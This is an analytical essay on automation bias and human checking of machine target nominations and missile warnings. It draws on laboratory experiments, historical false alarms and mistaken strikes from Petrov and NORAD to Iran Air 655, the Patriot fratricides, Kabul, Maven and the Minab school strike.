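Suppose a machine is wrong about 10 percent of its nominations and the operator misses 20 percent of those errors. The operator then approves two wrong targets in every 100 nominations. If a better machine is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but the operator relaxes and misses 60 percent of the errors, the number rises to three. If the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the number can't exceed one, even if nobody checks. So the danger is greatest when operators trust a machine enough to stop checking it, but it still makes enough errors to need checking.

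The calculation needs the machine's true error rate, which operators may not know if mistaken strikes never come to light. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether they had already seen it fail. The failures people saw changed their behavior more than long periods of good performance did. This suggests that trainers should let operators experience the machine's mistakes instead of just warning them that mistakes are possible.

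Experience with one kind of machine error may not make operators better at catching another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people trained on a simulated plant. Some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that the system could fail. Those who had experienced the missed faults checked the alarm more carefully afterward, but were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses. By analogy, an exercise in which the software misses launchers might teach operators to search for missed launchers without making them more suspicious of wrong labels.

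Rare errors are hard to spot even for people looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered images. They missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who checks highly accurate target nominations for the occasional mistake has a similar task.

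People may also lose skill if they rely on a machine for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes one that followed doctors before and after they began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. But if relying on AI did cause the decline, military analysts might also become worse at reading raw imagery, even if it remains available to them.

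### What people do with graded advice

Even perfectly reported uncertainty is useful only if people can combine it with what they know. Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley tested this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017). People judged whether a field of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. In some experiments the aid gave a graded answer showing how strong its evidence was, and in another it only named a color.

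The task has a known best strategy, which is to rely on the aid when its evidence is strong and on one's own impression when that is stronger. If the two make independent errors, their combined sensitivity is:

*d*′ (both) = √(*d*′ (person)² + *d*′ (aid)²)

Here *d*′ measures how well a judge can tell the two colors apart, and a score of 0 means guessing. A person who is right 84 percent of the time without the aid has a *d*′ of about 2, and the aid has a *d*′ of about 2.95. If their judgments were combined perfectly, they would reach a *d*′ of about 3.6, or 96 percent correct.

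Bartlett and McCarley compared the performance of people using an automated aid with the predictions of seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. People did about as well as the two least efficient models predicted. Graded answers from the aid helped them no more than plain ones. In a second paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (2019), they changed how the aid presented its answers, and people still used the advice inefficiently.

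This suggests that showing operators a percentage may not solve the problem. But judging colored dots requires no expertise, and the volunteers had little reason to study the aid. Although the 227 radiologists were experts, they had seen only 50 worked examples of the AI's output before they started. Operators who work with one system for months might learn to use its scores better.

Sets of possible labels have done somewhat better in trials. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial comparing conformal sets, which are short when the model's uncertainty is low and long when it is high, with fixed-size sets that contained the true label equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. The length of the set seems to have given them useful information about the model's uncertainty.

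The advantage of conformal prediction sets depends on the images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the sets with a display of the model's single best guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. The sets gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, particularly when the sets were short. This result is useful because unfamiliar images are common in war, though the participants were labeling pictures online.

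Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez studied 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024). Those who had to choose a label from the machine's set of options were more accurate on average than those who could overrule it. A force could not safely copy this rule for targeting, because the model may have no label for what the operator sees.

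Showing a machine's confidence can also change how much people trust it without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. When people saw the AI's confidence, they followed it more often in cases where it was confident, as they should, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggested that people may also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. If so, a good uncertainty output may show operators which cases to doubt, but operators will still need other evidence to resolve the doubt.

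### Wrong advice beside the original image

Several medical experiments show what happens when experts have the raw image and the machine is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

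| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experience. The very experienced radiologists were much better when the advice was wrong, but even they rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

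We can't attribute the whole drop to automation bias, because nobody read the mammograms without advice and it is unclear how many the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be. If it were wrong only 5 percent of the time, and inexperienced radiologists were as accurate as before with correct and with incorrect advice, they would be right about 77 percent of the time.

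*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* supplies the missing comparison on a small scale. Nine readers judged brain scans from 20 cases, both with and without AI. Where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Three people at each level is too few to show that experts are immune, but the result supports the view that the same image provides a check only for people who can read it well without help.

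A wrong output can also change what people do after they have read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging received false AI estimates of risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate. Similarly, a targeting analyst might correctly identify an ordinary truck but approve a strike because the software rates it a high threat. Tests that ask analysts only to label images would miss this mistake.

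General education about AI may not be enough to stop people from following its erroneous advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model.

### Cadets, civilians and unidentified aircraft

The largest experiment with a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. A teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually suggested an answer, and respondents could change theirs.

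Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more confident in a machine before it makes them better at judging it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where everyone could check the advice against the image, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI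 was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52 percent, about the same as guessing. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of that advantage. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets differ from other students in more than their training. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show that military education made the difference.

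They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that training had not reduced distrust of the machine. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the total of about 524 easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9). This suggests that it includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, where keeping a correct answer would count as rejecting the advice.

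Information about the machine's reliability did influence the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the teammate had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. The matched public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging for a force that wants to tell its operators how reliable a system is, but they had no means of testing the claim about reliability. The experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the supposedly well-tested teammate was no more accurate.

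Half of the pictures were harder, and in the hardest a feature needed for the identification was completely hidden, so respondents could not check the advice against the image. Comparing wrong switches on those pictures with wrong switches on the clear ones would have given some indication of the value of access to evidence, but the published accuracy results cover only the easier pictures.

Pilots and commanders' staffs have more at stake than survey respondents, and the little evidence on them is similar. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots decided better with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel through the controls that something didn't fit. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only described the icing. A 2007 study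 of simulated command decisions found the same pattern.

### The overall record

The broadest summary is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

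The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and today's AI is much stronger. If the pattern holds, adding a person to a better machine will more often reduce accuracy, at least when both work from the same data. The overall averages combine these cases with ones in which the person knew something the machine didn't, and that difference matters most for targeting.

Newer results partly confirm the earlier findings, including the radiology experiment, which tested a large group of professionals. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases with the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap between doctors and the best models on such cases is probably larger today.

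Breast screening results, by contrast, suggest that machine outputs can improve decisions. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the radiologists' workload by 44 percent. According to Sánchez, sensitivity in the completed trial was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, with no increase in false alarms.

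Besides giving advice, the Swedish system sorted scans by risk, so that most received one reader and the riskiest received two. Its success suggests that machines may help people more by directing their attention than by giving them a conclusion to approve. A targeting system could similarly use its uncertainty output to select nominations for checking by a drone or a second analyst, as long as the force also checked some of the high-scoring ones.

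No published experiment appears to have run the most direct test of this dispute, which would give trained military operators the same nominations under four conditions: a bare label, a label with a good uncertainty output, a bare label with an independent source, and a label with both. Operators would have the same total time in each condition, including any time spent consulting the source. The test would need to include some errors that the machine made with high confidence and some about a target's status rather than its type. The experimenters would count wrong approvals, wrong refusals and decisions that came too late.

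Such an experiment does not need to be large. If operators approve 40 percent of the wrong nominations in one condition and 20 percent in another, detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 wrong nominations per condition. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and each operator judges 100, that means 16 operators per condition, or 64 in all. The experiment would need more operators if some are much more careful than others, and many more to detect a smaller difference. At 72 seconds per decision, each operator would need two hours.

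## What happened when operators had other evidence?

Real operations offer a rougher test than that experiment would. Official inquiries have reconstructed several false alarms and mistaken attacks almost minute by minute, so we can ask what the machine showed, what other evidence existed, whether anyone used it and what followed. The sample is skewed because governments investigate disasters and famous near misses but rarely record cases where checking other evidence resolved the doubt.

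### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where officers watched for missile attacks. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) recounts that the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe that autumn, and Soviet leaders were worried about a coming NATO exercise. Petrov nevertheless judged the warning false and did not report an attack.

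Petrov later said he judged the alarm false mainly because the Americans would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. He had repeatedly been told in briefings to expect a massive attack, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of failures.

The silent radars were weak evidence at first because they could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon. For the first several minutes, they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so their silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It became informative only as time passed. Petrov therefore based his decision mostly on an expectation about how a war would begin.

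The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the picture, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up. The software meant to filter out such reflections failed. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the system had rated its warning's reliability as "highest", so its uncertainty output would have misled anyone who relied on it.

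Programmers rewrote the filter, and the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. Petrov's superiors first praised him but later reprimanded him over his paperwork, according to RFE/RL.

### The two-sensor rule

The American rule of dual phenomenology would have given Petrov a firmer reason for doubt. Under this rule, staff look for confirmation of a missile warning from two sensors that depend on different physical effects. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the rule to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars track the missile some minutes later. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would find no missile to track. Radars make different mistakes. In 1960, one in Greenland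 mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack, an error that an infrared satellite would be unlikely to make.

The rule matters because detections by a single sensor so often need checking. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American staff held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America, and none was an attack. Suppose that all 147 had begun with a satellite detection, and that radars, erring independently, would have wrongly confirmed one in every thousand. At about 98 detections a year, both systems would then report the same false alarm about once a decade. That would be a great improvement, but people would still have to judge those alarms.

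Two sensors can also confirm a launch without showing whether it is an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a submarine exercise, and at first it seemed that one might land in the United States. The missiles were real, so checking more sensors would not have revealed a machine error. Staff had to work out where the missile was going and why, much as a targeting officer has to find out what a correctly identified truck is doing.

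Waiting for the second sensor takes time. A land-based missile would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the American military handled this problem in a 2011 instruction. Warnings of attack on North America were supposed to be almost free of error. Regional commanders, who might face missiles with very short flight times, accepted more false reports to get warnings sooner.

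### Blank sensors behind a full display

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning center, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, test data had entered the live system. Displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed the same attack, but they were repeating NORAD's data, so their agreement added no evidence.

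The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off and that the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Officers then checked the raw data from the warning sensors and found no launches, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in this case. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display matched the all-out attack operators expected, so an officer who asked only whether it looked like the start of a war would have answered yes.

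The alarm of June 3, 1980, began at 2:26 a.m., when the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon then changed repeatedly and did not match. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. Messages that should have reported zero missiles had the digit 2 in random places, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

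The officers had evidence that did not pass through that chip. Satellites and one type of radar sent data on submarine missiles directly to all four main command posts, as well as to NORAD's computers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, says that these readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. The readings were blank, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

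Here, it mattered more that the data arrived by a separate route than that it came from a second type of sensor. The satellites and radars were all working correctly, so an officer with a direct feed from either one could have caught the mistake. But in 1983, a direct feed from the satellite would have shown the same misleading flashes. Operators can therefore use raw data to catch errors that software introduces after the sensor, but they need another source to catch errors in what the sensor detects.

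Even so, less than two minutes after the first false display, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific later took off. The fault recurred on June 6 while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again. Afterward, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Until then, a single source had been enough to trigger reversible steps, and the second source had prevented only irreversible ones. That arrangement makes sense when a delay could mean losing the bombers on the ground, but an adversary might see the engines start and take it as preparation for an attack.

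Evidence from the second source also prevented a call to the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone one night that 2,200 missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to wake Carter, he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The June date fits a nighttime call better, because that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning.

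These successes are limited as evidence because no attack ever came. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have had a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have recognized a real attack if stray data had appeared first, which the false alarms can't show.

### A climbing airliner

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

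The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the official inquiry found that it had been at 10,000 feet and climbing.

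There are two main explanations of why the crew reported a descent. The first is that they mixed up two aircraft. The airliner's original track number was 4474, but the ship's computer switched it to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that this was true of the Navy jet.

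The other explanation is psychological. The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), drew on the ship's recorded data and on specialists in combat stress. It suggested that crew members had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit a scenario they already believed, an effect it called "scenario fulfillment". They had heard warnings about Iranian F-14s, and an operator had wrongly linked a military transponder signal to the airliner. Both explanations could be correct, since people who expect an attack are less likely to question a report that an aircraft is diving toward them.

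The frigate USS Sides had its own radar, which showed the aircraft climbing gradually, with no electronic emissions typical of an F-14. Its captain, David Carlson, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture, and he did not pass on his conclusion.

Carlson's decision shows a danger of deferring to a better source. His assumption about the radar was reasonable, and following the more capable system would usually have served him well. But the Vincennes needed his conclusion because it came from people who had not made the same mistake, and independent evidence can't correct a mistake if the people who have it keep quiet whenever they disagree with a better machine.

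Of these cases, this one most strongly supports improving the machine's output. The computer already had the right altitude, but operators had to compare successive readings on a small screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing. An arrow showing this might have been enough, if it appeared beside the right track. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but it promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

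### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The Patriot air-defense system classifies objects by how they move, and in its automatic mode it can fire unless its crew intervenes. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified that jet as a ballistic missile.

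The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had little other evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture that headquarters had and relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, probably because of a fault. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the crew couldn't use the lack of a reply to tell a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from a missile.

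The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a later output from the same machine could have corrected the mistake without a second source. But waiting would have been dangerous if the classification had been right.

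The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. The two fatal errors amount to one in about 20,500 flights, so a developer could truthfully have called such mistakes extremely rare. But they were also two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent. A crew that knew only the per-flight rate would have trusted the classification far too much.

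*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that this kind of work sets air-defense operators up to fail. It holds that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system works, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and to be able to scrutinize the machine's targeting decisions. The operators who fired on the Tornado could have stopped the launch by pressing a button, but they had almost no information for judging when to do so.

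### Eight hours of video in Kabul

The people who ordered the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, had far more evidence. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American personnel had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They found such a car and followed it for about eight hours with drone video.

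The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. When he and his colleagues loaded containers of water into the car, the people watching thought the containers were explosives. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

There is no public report that AI nominated the car. People made the first mistake when they connected a general warning to a particular vehicle, and they didn't correct it when they watched the raw video. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

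Hours of video could have made the mistake worse by giving observers more events to misread. Suppose that an aid worker and a bomber are equally likely to load containers into a car, stop at an office or pick up a colleague. Each of these events then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it shouldn't change the estimated probability that the person is a bomber. If suspicious observers instead treat each event as twice as likely for a bomber, six events multiply the odds by 64. This raises an initial probability of 1 percent to 39 percent, when it should have stayed at 1 percent.

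The cameras couldn't show what was in the containers, so a ninth hour of video would probably not have helped. Someone who recognized one of Ahmadi's stops as an aid group's office could have provided a different kind of evidence. CNN reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

The military at first defended the strike. It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike. Said found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a separate team to challenge the conclusions of those planning a strike.

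### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

The earliest detailed public account of a strike that followed a Maven detection concerns the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound during the raid. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

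A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. The public record doesn't show what else the commander knew.

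Shabibi also compared strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to count the strikes and the minimum number of civilian deaths in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version that The Intercept published, gives these figures.

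| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but a rise that small could easily be due to chance.

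Even a clear rise wouldn't show that Maven caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and had let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars notes that an official first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven only after American attacks in Iraq in 2024. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules.

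According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information in the records from before 2019, so the main source of the data may have changed partway through the second period. It can also be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike.

The American military's figures are no better as a test. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child it killed in an April 2018 strike. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. A Pentagon investigation of the 2018 strike found that personnel had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). A developer who used the official count to measure Maven's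 errors would have had almost no errors to learn from.

The Somalia figures therefore don't establish that Maven increased harm, but they don't support the claim that it made strikes safer either. Maven's early models had detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book. That figure may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had obtained much of their training footage.

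### Why expectation matters

| Case | What the machine reported | What else was available | Did anyone use it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | A full-scale attack | Raw sensor data | Yes | Fighters took off, then stood down |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Direct sensor readings | Yes | Bomber crews started engines, then stood down |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missiles, high reliability | Radars that could not yet see a launch | Partly | Petrov judged the alarm false |
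| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft | Another ship's radar | No, its captain kept quiet | 290 deaths |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radar missile | Almost nothing | No | Two deaths |
| Syria, 2019 | A vehicle | Unknown | Unknown | Two deaths, by the survivor's account |
| Kabul, 2021 | No known AI nomination | Eight hours of video | Yes, but observers misread it | Ten deaths |

Operators corrected the error with raw evidence when that evidence clearly settled the question that mattered. A missile launch produces heat and a radar track, and in 1979 and 1980 the sensors detected neither. The officers also knew where to look and could ask colleagues at other posts. In Kabul, operators had to judge what a man intended, and the video would have looked much the same whether he was a bomber or an aid worker. Operators in that position need a different source of evidence more than a clearer picture.

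Expectation is harder to assess because it helped Petrov and did harm in Kabul. It is not an error in itself. Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive was a reason to doubt a warning of only five missiles, and a careful reasoner would count that belief once, in the prior odds. The observers in Kabul seem to have counted theirs repeatedly. They began with a suspicion, used it to interpret each ambiguous event, and then treated those interpretations as new support for it. Experiments have found a related problem in people who open all the right readings and still follow a machine's wrong diagnosis.

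A machine's nomination can lead operators to expect a threat before they look at the raw evidence, as the warning about a white Corolla did in Kabul. Plainly blank sensor readings are harder to misinterpret, but expectations can still affect how people interpret them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In a crisis, officers who expected an attack might have wondered whether the blank sensors were broken.

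## Would independent evidence or a better output have prevented the Minab school strike?

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had access to the evidence they needed. About seven years before the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, an American analyst reportedly recognized the building as a school, but the people who prepared the attack never found out.

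The strike took place on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that at about 9:40 a.m. staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began telephoning parents to collect their children. One father took his son away and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people died and has identified 157 of them, including 123 children.

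The AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, describes three impacts. It reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first and that the second hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone looked at the result of the first missile before the others hit.

### What officials have published

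The Pentagon does not appear to have released its report on the strike or any of its findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is openly hostile to the administration. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. He has since said that nobody did it on purpose and that he doesn't think the United States did it.

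A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published findings. In September, according to Crust News, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said the school was clearly identifiable and the failure to update the target database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the UN report was not credible.

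Just Security is more cautious about the war crime, which requires intent, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. But it argues that using data years out of date for a fixed site is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Almost everything else about the cause comes from unnamed officials, often through one newspaper's summary of another's reporting.

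### An old entry in the target database

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the military's target database, still classified the building as part of the base. According to press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry, officers at Central Command took the strike coordinates from the DIA's entry without checking whether it was still correct.

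Sources disagree about how easy the change was to see. Albergotti describes it as subtle in satellite images, while Just Security calls the painted walls and sports field strong signs of a school. Wall paint that is obvious from the street is hard to see from above, and military bases also have sports fields. The new fence and separate entrances would be most informative to someone who compared the image with an older one.

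The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites New York Times reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the building's conversion. If both dates are right, the age of the imagery doesn't explain the mistake, because even the old pictures should have shown the fence and the sports field, though a reviewer would have needed a reason to look for them.

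The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that in 2019 the analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag the changes, but the tool had no link to the target database. An unnamed American official gave the AP a similar account and added that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. Both accounts seem to come from people familiar with the same inquiry, so we can't count either as independent confirmation of the other.

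The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the target database, MIDB, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

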